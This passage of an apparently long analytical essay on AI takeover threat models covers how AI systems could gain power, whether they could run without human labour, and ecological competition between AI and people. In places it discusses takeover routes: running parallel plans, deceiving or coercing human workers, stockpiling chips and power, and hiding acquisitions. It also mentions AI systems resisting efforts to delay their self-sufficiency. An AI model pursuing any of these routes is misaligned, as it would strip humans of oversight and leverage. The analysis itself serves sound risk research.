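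Giving the person and the AI separate parts of a task might help. Teams that worked this way did better in the 2026 results, although the researchers warn that this is only an association. The experiments scored performance on set tasks, most of which had a right answer, and none could measure the value of a person's veto when the AI pursues a different goal.

### What thinking cannot hurry

Some things are unpredictable no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow into large forecast errors. If the error doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and greater intelligence could not replace the missing measurements. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, believe that elections and other geopolitical events are similar,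 and that trained people already forecast them about as well as anyone can.

Noahpinion answers that some things that look lawless may follow regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but not for an AI. Linguists failed for decades to find simple rules that explained how people communicate, and then language models learned to communicate without any such rules. Plasmas or economies might also follow regularities that only an AI could grasp. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that human forecasters have reached the limit of what can be predicted.

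Unpredictability also limits schemes for taking power. A plan with 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of working, would succeed only about 36% of the time. MIRI points out that a superintelligence could prepare many plans and would need only one to succeed. Three independent plans of this kind would give it a 74% chance. However, a failed attempt to seize power would alert people, so later attempts would probably have worse odds.

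In a contest, an AI system only has to foresee the future better than its opponent does, even if it doesn't foresee it well. Grace counts competition among the activities with plenty of room for superhuman performance, because being slightly better remains an advantage for as long as the opponent keeps competing.

Another limit is that experiments take time. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* argues that the difficulty of building things in the real world, rather than a shortage of intelligence, holds back economic growth today. MIRI concedes some of this, remarking that a car 100 times faster wouldn't let anyone do the shopping 100 times faster. But it expects fast thinkers to need fewer tests. Engineers who design space probes can't afford many trial launches, so they plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. A mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person would have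 a similar reason to plan, because every test would seem as slow as a launch.

Waiting for experiments would slow MIRI's nation much as it would slow Amodei's country of geniuses. If a research project is 99% thinking and 1% waiting, thinking 10,000 times faster makes the whole project about 100 times faster. MIRI's nation would then make about two years of progress a week instead of 200. If waiting takes up 10% of the project, the nation would make about ten weeks of progress a week. Slow experiments would therefore remove most of the advantage MIRI describes, but the rest could still be decisive if it lasted a few years.

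Institutions can delay AI's effects more than experiments do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the models. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They criticise people who end the discussion at such a bottleneck, and think it should start there, because regulators can change their procedures and some tests might move to simulations.

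Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the economic and social transformation would take decades and that people and organisations would have most of the control.

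This is good evidence about how quickly hospitals and law firms will change. It is weaker evidence about a hostile AI system, because many institutional delays, such as a drug company's wait for regulatory approval, wouldn't slow down anyone building a weapon in secret. The unpredictability of chaotic systems and the time experiments take would still limit a hostile system, as they limit a drug company.

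### If AI systems did gain power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales argues that humans wouldn't necessarily lose power even if AI systems gained a great deal of it. He thinks the usual argument that they would confuses two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to do things, and *power-over* is the capacity to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses. But one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and with it power-to, while the patients gain health. The claim that AI systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal is about power-to, so it doesn't follow that people would lose anything.

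Bales also separates three kinds of loss. In *domination*, AI systems use illegitimate power to control people. In *incapacitation*, people can no longer get food and shelter, form relationships or build decent lives. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation is going. One can happen without the others. For example, if AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to humans, people might live very well but have no say in almost everything that happened.

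An AI system might seek control over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This would make sense only if the system were strong enough to control people but weak enough to need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and doubts that it necessarily exists, because a system able to control humanity might not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. The system would also have to gain more from force than from trade. Nations often trade for what they could try to seize, because wars are expensive and the victim may fight back. People resisting an AI system would also have help from other AI systems.

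The danger remains above the Goldilocks zone, because a system could ruin people without controlling them, by taking the resources they live on. Bales thinks that whether a system would do this depends mainly on how far its goals extend. A trading system that has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute needs very little, but a system that tries to make as much money as possible, with no limit or end date, could always use more. Many modest systems might also use up the world's resources together, a possibility that Bales mentions but leaves aside.

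Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people and have open-ended goals, as Yudkowsky and others expect. But Bales considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative, and is sceptical that a takeover will happen. Bales seems right that the case depends on these assumptions, but the analysis is less reassuring than it might appear, because companies have an obvious reason to build systems with open-ended goals such as increasing profit.

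### When intelligence turns into power

MIRI and Grace disagree most deeply about whether intelligence is enough to acquire whatever else power requires. In MIRI's account, a superintelligence starts without money, allies or weapons and gets them by outthinking everyone. Grace knows of no reason to think that greater intelligence will eventually outweigh greater resources. No experiment has come close to settling this disagreement.

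The claim that greater intelligence would bring AI systems power is much more plausible if they don't have to start with nothing. They would need to act together on a large scale, keep the money and knowledge they produce, and have machines or people that keep obeying them after their owners object. Under those conditions, a moderate lead in intelligence over humans would be enough in contests that depend mainly on thinking and last long enough for the lead to compound.

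In late 2026, AI systems meet the first of these conditions only when a company arranges it. OpenAI chose the problem its 10,000 agents worked on together, kept the proof, and could have stopped the agents at any time. The other conditions depend largely on what people decide to hand over, including bank accounts, property rights, control of factories and command of weapons. Handing over each of these will probably look useful at the time, and people will find it harder to take them back once they rely on the results.

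## Whether AI systems could keep running without people

Butler thought that machines could not keep running without people to feed and repair them. That is still true in late 2026. If everyone on Earth stopped work, AI systems would shut down, most of them probably within days or weeks. The fourth premise, that AI systems can sustain themselves without human labour, is false for now, and forecasts of when it might become true differ by decades.

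### From the power supply to the mine

Without people, the electricity supply would fail first. Most data centres depend on a public grid, where people balance supply against demand, deliver fuel, clear fallen trees from power lines and replace worn parts. Nobody has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, and guesses range from days to months. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, but these also wear out.

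Cooling systems also need people to maintain them. Software can detect a failing pump and move the work to other machines, but a technician has to replace the pump. An unattended data centre would therefore gradually lose capacity, even if its power never failed.

The chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, according to a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. If each chip lasts six years, an AI population running on a million chips needs roughly 167,000 new ones a year to stay the same size.

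Making new chips requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra traces it back to specialised mines for very pure quartz. Manufacturers turn the quartz into silicon wafers, and chip factories use lithography machines to pattern circuits onto them. Much of the routine factory work is probably already automated, but people still install the machines, work out why one is producing faulty chips, and repair it. At the mines, people operate or supervise the diggers and trucks. Each stage has only a few major suppliers, scattered across the world, and engineers often learn the work from one another, as they do at the mirror maker Zeiss.

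A production chain stops if any job it depends on goes undone. If it needs 1,000 kinds of job and machines can do 990 of them, output still falls to zero once the people leave and the spare parts run out.

### What self-sufficiency requires

By Cotra's definition, a self-sufficient AI population must be able to keep copying itself indefinitely without people, not just keep running. At first, the systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, so more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would need new mines and power stations, and substitutes for materials that ran short. They would also have to cope with their own pollution and with rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra expects all this to require new science.

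An AI system could have every necessary skill and still not be self-sufficient, because the machines it would need might not be in place. Suppose it could run a power station through robots, but the power company had kept its human crew and never bought any robots. If the crew died, the system would have to build and install the robots before the electricity failed.

Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition, because she expects deployment to follow ability quickly. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers would race to automate their own work, and an AI company could take over parts of the chain that moved too slowly. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Quick adoption is plausible for chip designers, but power companies and mines look more like the slow institutions that Kapoor and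 colleagues describe.

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, listed 21 technologies that AI systems would need to be self-sufficient, from self-repair and energy supply to ethical judgement. He then asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate the difficulty of each one with different amounts of human help. Four of the five sets of ratings were broadly consistent. In these, the technologies might take several decades with full human support. Without any, many would take between several decades and more than a century, and self-replication was among the hardest. In the fifth set, Gemini rated the technologies as easier the less people helped.

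Yamakawa warns against trusting these predictions much, and the chatbots are now several generations old, so the list of technologies is more useful than the dates.

### Ten years or fifty

In a 2026 debate in Asterisk, Cotra said that self-sufficient AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years. Her opponent, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, and he thought there was a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

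Lee bases much of this on experience. Six years earlier, he visited a university where small wheeled robots were delivering lunches, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company has grown a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere. The software in Waymo's self-driving cars handled about 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, yet Waymo still needs years to replace most taxi drivers. These cases are a good reason to doubt short forecasts, but they aren't enough to determine whether the right forecast is fifteen years or fifty.

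### Hands, and the models that control them

Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough bodies. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up something fragile requires exactly the right force, and human hands have many touch sensors and move very precisely. According to the debate's moderator, Clara Collier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers lack even the sensors to collect the data that would teach robots to handle things as people do. Others reply that robots could combine different sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of cameras. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies.

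If Cotra is right, a better model should make an existing robot much more useful. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts, from which it could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. Full success scored 100, with partial credit for partial progress.

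| Model | Average score | Full successes in 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages around it. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none of them got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. The tests also used a simulated robot, which never wears out.

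A month earlier, Artificial Analysis had previewed a test with physical robot arms in its own lab. Others have also tried language models on real hardware. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams considers the painting the model produced after five rounds astonishingly good. Anthropic gave Claude models control of a robot dog, but they struggled to move a beach ball precisely.

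Real robots are also expensive to control this way. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks of one benchmark, the best language model fully completed one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 of computing per completed task. A person paid $30 an hour would cost $15 for that half hour.

The trend supports Cotra's view. Playground compares robot-control systems by their odds of outscoring an older system on the same benchmark. For two years, the best system's odds doubled about every five months, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. On precision tasks, the best system made no measurable progress in the year to August, then its odds rose 21-fold in three months. Most of the overall jump came from new language models and did not require better robot hands. If the recent pace continued for another year, the best system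 would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, at around $12 each. At the older pace, it would complete about a quarter. Three months is a short period to extrapolate from, so the actual result could easily fall between the two.

Sometimes a robot fails only because it lacks a piece of common sense. In an October simulation reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it succeeded. All four language models in the test still did worse than a specialised robot-control program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

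Keeping a data centre or power grid running involves many unfamiliar faults, which robots handle worst. In February, *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that robots could pick varied goods in warehouses with over 99% reliability, but that no robot had attempted to connect the cables inside a cramped computer case. It identifies the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places without much retraining. Speed matters less. Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but one that is four times slower can do five hours of human work in a 20-hour day.

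### Wear and repair

Lee worries about durability at least as much as dexterity. He contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week isn't worth buying, however capable the model that controls it.

Without people, whether a robot population grows or shrinks depends on how long each robot lasts. Each robot has to do more work in its lifetime than it takes to replace it. Suppose a replacement takes 200 hours of robot labour, including mining and making the parts. If each robot runs nonstop but lasts only a week, it works 168 hours, and the population dies out. If it lasts five years, it works about 44,000 hours, enough to build more than 200 replacements, so building just one leaves most of its time for other work.

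Cotra had no direct answer to this, and the benchmarks don't measure it. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids, gives Lee some support. It told Global Times that building a working prototype, designing for mass production and setting up long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

### Making enough robots

Lee expects that replacing human labour would take 100 million or a billion robots, and he thinks it would take ten to twenty years to reach that number after the first robot with all the necessary abilities. Once robot production was clearly growing, Cotra would extrapolate from that growth, as forecasters do with solar panels.

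Production of humanoid robots is growing. Companies installed about 16,000 worldwide in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Makers shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). DIGITIMES expects the total for 2026 to exceed 50,000.

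Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ widely. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives 22,000 worldwide, and TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. But Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) cites a Chinese industry report that puts China's shipments alone at over 40,000.

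If makers ship 50,000 robots in 2026 and double that every year, they will have made about 102 million by the end of 2036, just inside Cotra's ten years. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecasts slower growth, with shipments of over 510,000 in 2030. That is about 79% a year, and at that rate the total would pass 100 million in 2038. Both calculations assume that no robots wear out. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that growth could also speed up sharply if robots became good enough, because billions of people do physical work and demand would be nearly unlimited.

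*The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 analysis of a fully automated economy, estimates how fast such an economy could expand. It uses American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others. Assume that $30,000 robots have replaced all physical workers, that computers have replaced the rest, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. The remaining limit is how fast mines, factories and machines can produce more mines, factories and machines. With equipment running at emergency levels, this economy grows at a continuous rate of about 0.79 a year, before allowing for construction delays, and so doubles in

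ln 2 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.88 years,

or about ten and a half months. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much, it would double in just over two years at today's level of equipment use. The present economy has too many services and too little heavy industry to grow like that, and would need several years to change.

One reader objected that chip production might be the bottleneck because it is so complex and has such long lead times. The author replied that it makes up too small a share of physical capital to be the likely bottleneck, but hadn't studied it in detail. The analysis doesn't help estimate when AI systems could become self-sufficient, because it assumes that robots can already do every job. But it suggests that Lee's figure of ten to twenty years for scaling up could be too long if robots could build most of what they needed.

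### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra replies that companies could train AI systems on this work before the systems had to do it alone, since AI developers want far more chips than TSMC can make. Even without that training, she argues, a sufficiently capable system could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee accepts that companies will try to automate such work, but isn't sure how much they would gain, because routine tasks in chip factories are probably automated already.

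Cotra's first reply is stronger for the chip factories than for their suppliers. Collier pointed out that the supply chain includes thousands of components that nobody has much reason to automate individually. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, much as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. Her second reply depends on AI systems learning on the job, which was still one of their weaknesses in late 2026, and on the power staying on while they learn.

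### How many people the machines would still need

Self-sufficient AI systems would need no people at all, but Cotra thinks weaker milestones may matter more for policy. One is the point at which a thousand unskilled people could sustain an AI population, with the AI instructing them through cameras and earpieces they wear. Lee agrees that this kind of arrangement could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

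Lee's reason is that the work is spread across many places. A robot might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine to do the rest, and somebody else has to climb a telephone pole in another country to replace a cable. One person working 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168, so keeping one person on site around the clock takes about five people. If the chain had 20,000 sites, it would need 100,000 people even with almost everything automated, and that number would fall only if some sites needed nobody.

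Companies may have little reason to remove those last workers. Lee expects companies to pair specialised robots with a person who brings them parts and fixes breakdowns, because this is cheaper than buying a robot that can do everything. He therefore regards humanoids as the best early warning of full automation. So far, most humanoids don't do the jobs that sustain AI. IDC found that more than 85% of humanoid deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and Counterpoint Research puts manufacturing at 13% and warehousing at 5% in the first half of 2026.

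Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to keep it running. She would like to see a detailed count of the people, machines and power plants behind a few million AI systems, repeated over time to show how quickly the number of people is falling. Nobody has done this count.

### Routes around the robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories to make tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence, she suggests that AI might eventually run inside something like bacteria, which can multiply within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

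Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades to develop. He observes that aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Bacteria prove that microscopic self-copying machines are possible, but not that such machines could run anything like a modern AI model, or that thinking harder would replace years of laboratory work.

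A smaller population might also scavenge. For example, a human-level AI might run on one chip, powered by a solar panel, and control two robots. Each working chip and panel the robots found in the ruins would support another copy, and each robot they built from scrap would speed up the search. The population would not need the public grid, and it would have plenty to scavenge for years. But this scenario assumes that a model that could run the recovery would fit on very few chips, and that two robots could build a third from scrap. If each robot took thousands of chips to control, the population could run out of salvageable chips before it learned to make new ones.

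### Bodies that repair themselves

People need far less than AI systems do to survive. Wounds heal, food grows over much of the Earth, and people reproduce without factories. For most of history, humans had no industry. Today's eight billion people couldn't all live that way, because farm yields would collapse without machines, but some would probably survive.

A collapse of industry could shrink the human population but stop every running AI instance, because AI systems can't fall back on simpler technology as people can. A model's weights might survive on a disk for years, but they do nothing without chips and electricity, and there would be nobody to load them.

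*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draws a different lesson from human history. It argues that a handful of people built a technological civilisation from nothing, so a superintelligence that began with human factories, robots and DNA laboratories shouldn't find it especially hard. Those would be an enormous advantage, but early humans could take as long as they liked because their bodies kept working in the meantime. An AI system would have to finish before its chips wore out, or get people to keep supplying new ones.

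### Control without self-sufficiency

An AI system that still needs people could not survive killing them all. It could practise every necessary skill beforehand, but AI Impacts argues in a post that people would notice an AI system making chips or maintaining its own grid far more easily than a hidden goal. One reader objected that the post never tries to solve the problem as the AI would, and so overlooks partial solutions. For instance, a stockpile of chips and a private solar farm might give the system years to learn the rest.

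Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control even while they still depended on people for key physical tasks. The systems could pay, deceive or threaten people to do this work, and many workers might never know whose orders they were following.

Yamakawa describes human physical work as a bargaining chip that people could use to keep the relationship with AI beneficial to both sides. But it gives them leverage only if they can refuse to work. If power workers walked out to stop an AI system, water pumps and hospitals would lose electricity too, and the strikers' own families would suffer. Refusal also becomes less effective as the system needs fewer people. If it needs 10,000 workers and a million could do the job, it can replace anyone who refuses. Cotra considers the point at which AI needs only a few thousand people especially important, because a small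 group of willing or coerced workers would then be enough. People could therefore lose most of their leverage well before AI became self-sufficient.

Yamakawa suggests that humanity could delay AI self-sufficiency to keep that leverage. Keeping human crews at a few indispensable points, such as the maintenance of lithography machines, might be enough. However, each company in the chain would gain by automating its own part, and Yamakawa warns that AI systems intent on survival might resist the delay.

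AI systems' dependence on people also gives people a warning sign to watch for. Cotra points out that an AI system trying to take over would have to become more self-sufficient, for example by acquiring its own chips, power or robots. These acquisitions would stand out now, while people make nearly all such purchases, but much less once companies routinely let AI agents order equipment and run factories.

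## Competition for the same energy, land and materials

An AI population that could keep running without people might still need some of the same resources as people. Ecologists have studied competition for shared resources for about a century. Their best-known result is *competitive exclusion*, in which one population displaces another that depends on the same limiting resource.

### When two species need the same thing

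Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, wrote that "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that don't interbreed live in exactly the same way, share the same territory, and multiply at even slightly different rates, the slower-growing one eventually dies out.

Hardin illustrates this with an imaginary bank where one depositor earns 2% interest and the other earns 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, in proportion to what each holds. Eventually the second depositor has all the money. The limit on savings represents the finite food and shelter in a habitat.

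If the two start with equal deposits, the slower one's share takes about 47,000 years to fall to 1%. But if one depositor earned 2% a year and the other doubled their money every year, the faster one could go from 1% of the bank to 99% in 14 years.

The Russian biologist Georgii Gause studied such competition in the 1930s using *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that lives in water. In *The Struggle for Existence*, he describes putting five of them in a small tube of food, where their numbers levelled off at about 375 by the fourth day. The population achieved 94.5% of its potential growth on the first day, but only 1.6% on the fourth, when it was near its limit.

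Gause also grew different species together. According to Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *Paramecium caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia*, because both fed mainly on floating bacteria. But it could coexist with *P. bursaria*, because that species fed mainly on yeast.

Hardin didn't think that experiments alone could prove or refute the principle, because a believer can count one species dying out as confirmation and, if both survive, look for some difference in how they live. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply published in the same journal four months later, found little justification for the principle as usually stated and warned that such a "trite maxim" might lead people to neglect important evidence. Plankton are hard to reconcile with the principle, since many species share the same water and the same few nutrients. The principle is therefore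 more useful for prompting people to ask what lets two competitors coexist than for predicting that one of them will die out.

Even when exclusion happens, the winner can be hard to predict. Hardin describes how Thomas Park and colleagues spent more than a decade keeping two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but not always the same one, even when the researchers held conditions as constant as they could.

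### A worked example

Two populations rarely need exactly the same things. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which Gause used, allow for partial overlap. For an AI population A and a human population H, they are

dA/dt = rA(K − A − αH) / K

dH/dt = sH(L − H − βA) / L

Here dA/dt and dH/dt are the rates at which the AI and human populations grow or shrink, and r and s are their growth rates per member with unlimited room. K is the AI population's *carrying capacity*, the largest number the environment could support without humans, and L is the human carrying capacity without AI. The overlap α is the number of AI places that one human takes up, and β is the number of human places that one AI system takes up. An overlap is 0 if the two need entirely different things and near 1 if they use the same things in about the same amounts.

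Growth stops when there is no room left. If both populations survive, they settle at

A = (K − αL) / (1 − αβ) and H = (L − βK) / (1 − αβ).

Suppose the environment could support 150 units of AI alone or 100 units of humans alone. The table shows the result for different overlaps, with α and β equal.

| Overlap each way | AI settles at | Humans settle at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 135 | 73 |
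| 0.5 | 133 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 141 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 150 | 0 |

With an overlap of 0.5, both populations persist, which ecologists would call coexistence, even though humans lose two-thirds of their number and AI loses a ninth. With an overlap of 0.8, the human population falls to zero.

Humans can survive alongside an established AI population only if the overlap β multiplied by AI's carrying capacity K is smaller than the human carrying capacity L. Doubling the overlap therefore endangers humans as much as doubling AI's carrying capacity. With the capacities in the table, the overlap must stay below two-thirds. If AI's capacity were 1,500 instead of 150, humans would disappear at any overlap above about 0.07, so a very large AI population could displace people even if it needed little of what they need.

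In this model, a faster growth rate brings the outcome sooner but doesn't change it, unless both overlaps are so large that a head start determines the winner.

### How far the needs overlap

People need food, fresh water and a mild climate, while AI systems need electricity, chips and cooling. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) cites Hardin's competitive exclusion principle but says we can't answer whether AI competes with humans for the same niche.

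Humans and AI systems directly need few of the same things, since people can survive without chips and computers don't need food. Ecologists expect that two competitors can coexist when the first can survive on less of one resource and the second on less of another. However, different needs can draw on the same inputs. A sunny field can grow wheat or hold solar panels, and a river can irrigate crops or cool a data centre. People and AI systems also both need metals such as copper, which, unlike electricity, can be recycled.

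AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. The chips in Li and Bye's projection would draw 31 gigawatts, excluding cooling, which is less than 1% of the roughly 3,500 gigawatts the world generates on average.

Water matters more locally. Evaporating a litre and a half of water removes roughly a kilowatt-hour of heat. A one-gigawatt data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would use about 36 million litres a day, as much as 120,000 people use at home at 300 litres each. That would be a serious burden on a dry town. Operators can recirculate the water instead, but this usually takes more electricity.

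The buildings take up little land, but their power supply may need a lot. A solar farm in a sunny place produces about 12 megawatts per square kilometre, averaged over day and night, so one gigawatt takes about 80 square kilometres. The world has roughly 0.2 hectares of cropland per person, so the same area of average cropland feeds about 40,000 people.

These figures give a rough value for β, the number of human places one AI system takes up. A gigawatt can run between 2.6 million and 61 million agents, depending on the chips. If solar panels on farmland supplied that power, each agent would take up between 0.0007 and 0.015 of one person's share of the world's cropland. It would take between 500 billion and 12 trillion agents to fill all of that cropland, and they would use about 57 times as much electricity as the world generates today. Builders would presumably put solar panels in deserts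 and build nuclear reactors long before they used that much farmland.

AI's share is small today, but it could grow quickly. Going from 31 gigawatts to that level would take fewer than 13 doublings. If AI's power supply doubled every ten and a half months, like the fully automated economy in *The AI industrial explosion*, that would take about eleven years. The world's power supply has never grown nearly that fast, and it couldn't while people still had to build it.

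A large enough AI population could also harm people by warming the climate. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. If AI systems ran on 1.2 million gigawatts of nuclear power, about 340 times the world's present electricity generation, they would add around 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is close to the net heating effect of all human emissions so far. AI systems could cool their hardware and keep running even if the warming ruined harvests.

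Nearly all the energy and matter in the solar system is outside Earth, and a growing AI population might eventually prefer to get its supplies there. But it would start on Earth, where resources are easiest to reach, so it would probably use those first.

### Voters and data centres

For now, people decide how much land, water and power AI gets. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states to restrict construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

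In terms of the equations, these voters were lowering K, AI's carrying capacity, which *Paramecium caudatum* could not do to its rival. But the voters were opposing companies, not AI systems with aims of their own, and a company that loses in one town can try to build in another. The results are good evidence that people still control the land, but much weaker evidence that they would refuse the next data centre if their own incomes and hospitals depended on it.

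### What happened to the Neanderthals

The closest historical parallel is probably the disappearance of the Neanderthals, who had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years. Modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals were gone within about 5,000 years (Stanford News, 2016). *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined archaeological finds with simulations of the ancient climate and found that the two populations had used similar niches, as competitive exclusion requires.

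In *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) added each species' level of culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations. *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) describes the resulting feedback, in which a cultural lead made a group more dominant and dominance increased its lead. A cultural lead could therefore be enough for modern humans to drive Neanderthals to extinction, even if the two species were equally intelligent. The model doesn't explain why Neanderthals didn't copy the better tools.

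AI systems could benefit from a similar feedback loop if their work paid for more chips and those chips produced better AI. People might be able to copy some of the AI systems' discoveries, but they couldn't use them as quickly.

A year later, Feldman co-wrote *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* (Kolodny and Feldman, 2017), in which modern humans needed no advantage to replace Neanderthals. The model divided Europe into territories that each held one band of hunter-gatherers. At each step, a randomly chosen band died out and a copy of another band took its place, regardless of species. Occasionally, a band of modern humans arrived from Africa and had a chance of filling a vacancy.

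In this model, the Neanderthals always disappear, because more modern humans will arrive if those in Europe die out, but nobody can replace the Neanderthals. With 100 territories, the descendants of a newly established band of modern humans have roughly a 1% chance of eventually holding all of Europe. If 300 bands establish themselves one after another, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

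Kolodny and Feldman also simulated Neanderthals migrating to Africa, where the modern human population was ten times as large. Even when equal numbers migrated in each direction, Neanderthals won only about 10% of the time. A small advantage wouldn't have saved them either, because chance can easily outweigh it in a small population.

The model fits the archaeological record reasonably well. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that the two species had coexisted for 12,000 years, longer than the Stanford account allows. For a European population of 5,000 in bands of 50, they could reject the model only if territories changed hands less than about once every 500 years. They claim that the Neanderthals' disappearance doesn't show that the two species differed in capability, though they don't claim that the species were equally capable.

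Others doubt that competition was necessary for the Neanderthals to go extinct. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) found that their small numbers might explain it, even if they had been identical to modern humans. Small populations are more vulnerable to inbreeding, bad luck and Allee effects, in which individuals do worse when there are too few others around, for example to mate with.

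The Neanderthals' extinction is therefore poor evidence that the more intelligent group wins. The neutral model also suggests that being as capable as their competitors would not be enough to keep people safe. Factories can keep adding AI systems, much as migration from Africa kept adding modern humans, and people have no comparable way to add to their numbers.

But chance alone couldn't displace today's humans soon enough to matter. In the neutral model, the time to replacement grows with the square of the population, so a hundred times as many bands would last about ten thousand times as long. Kolodny and Feldman cite estimates of 5,000 to 70,000 Neanderthals, and there are now eight billion people. AI systems could displace humans only if they had a real advantage or if people deliberately kept handing over land and power.

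### Partners or rivals

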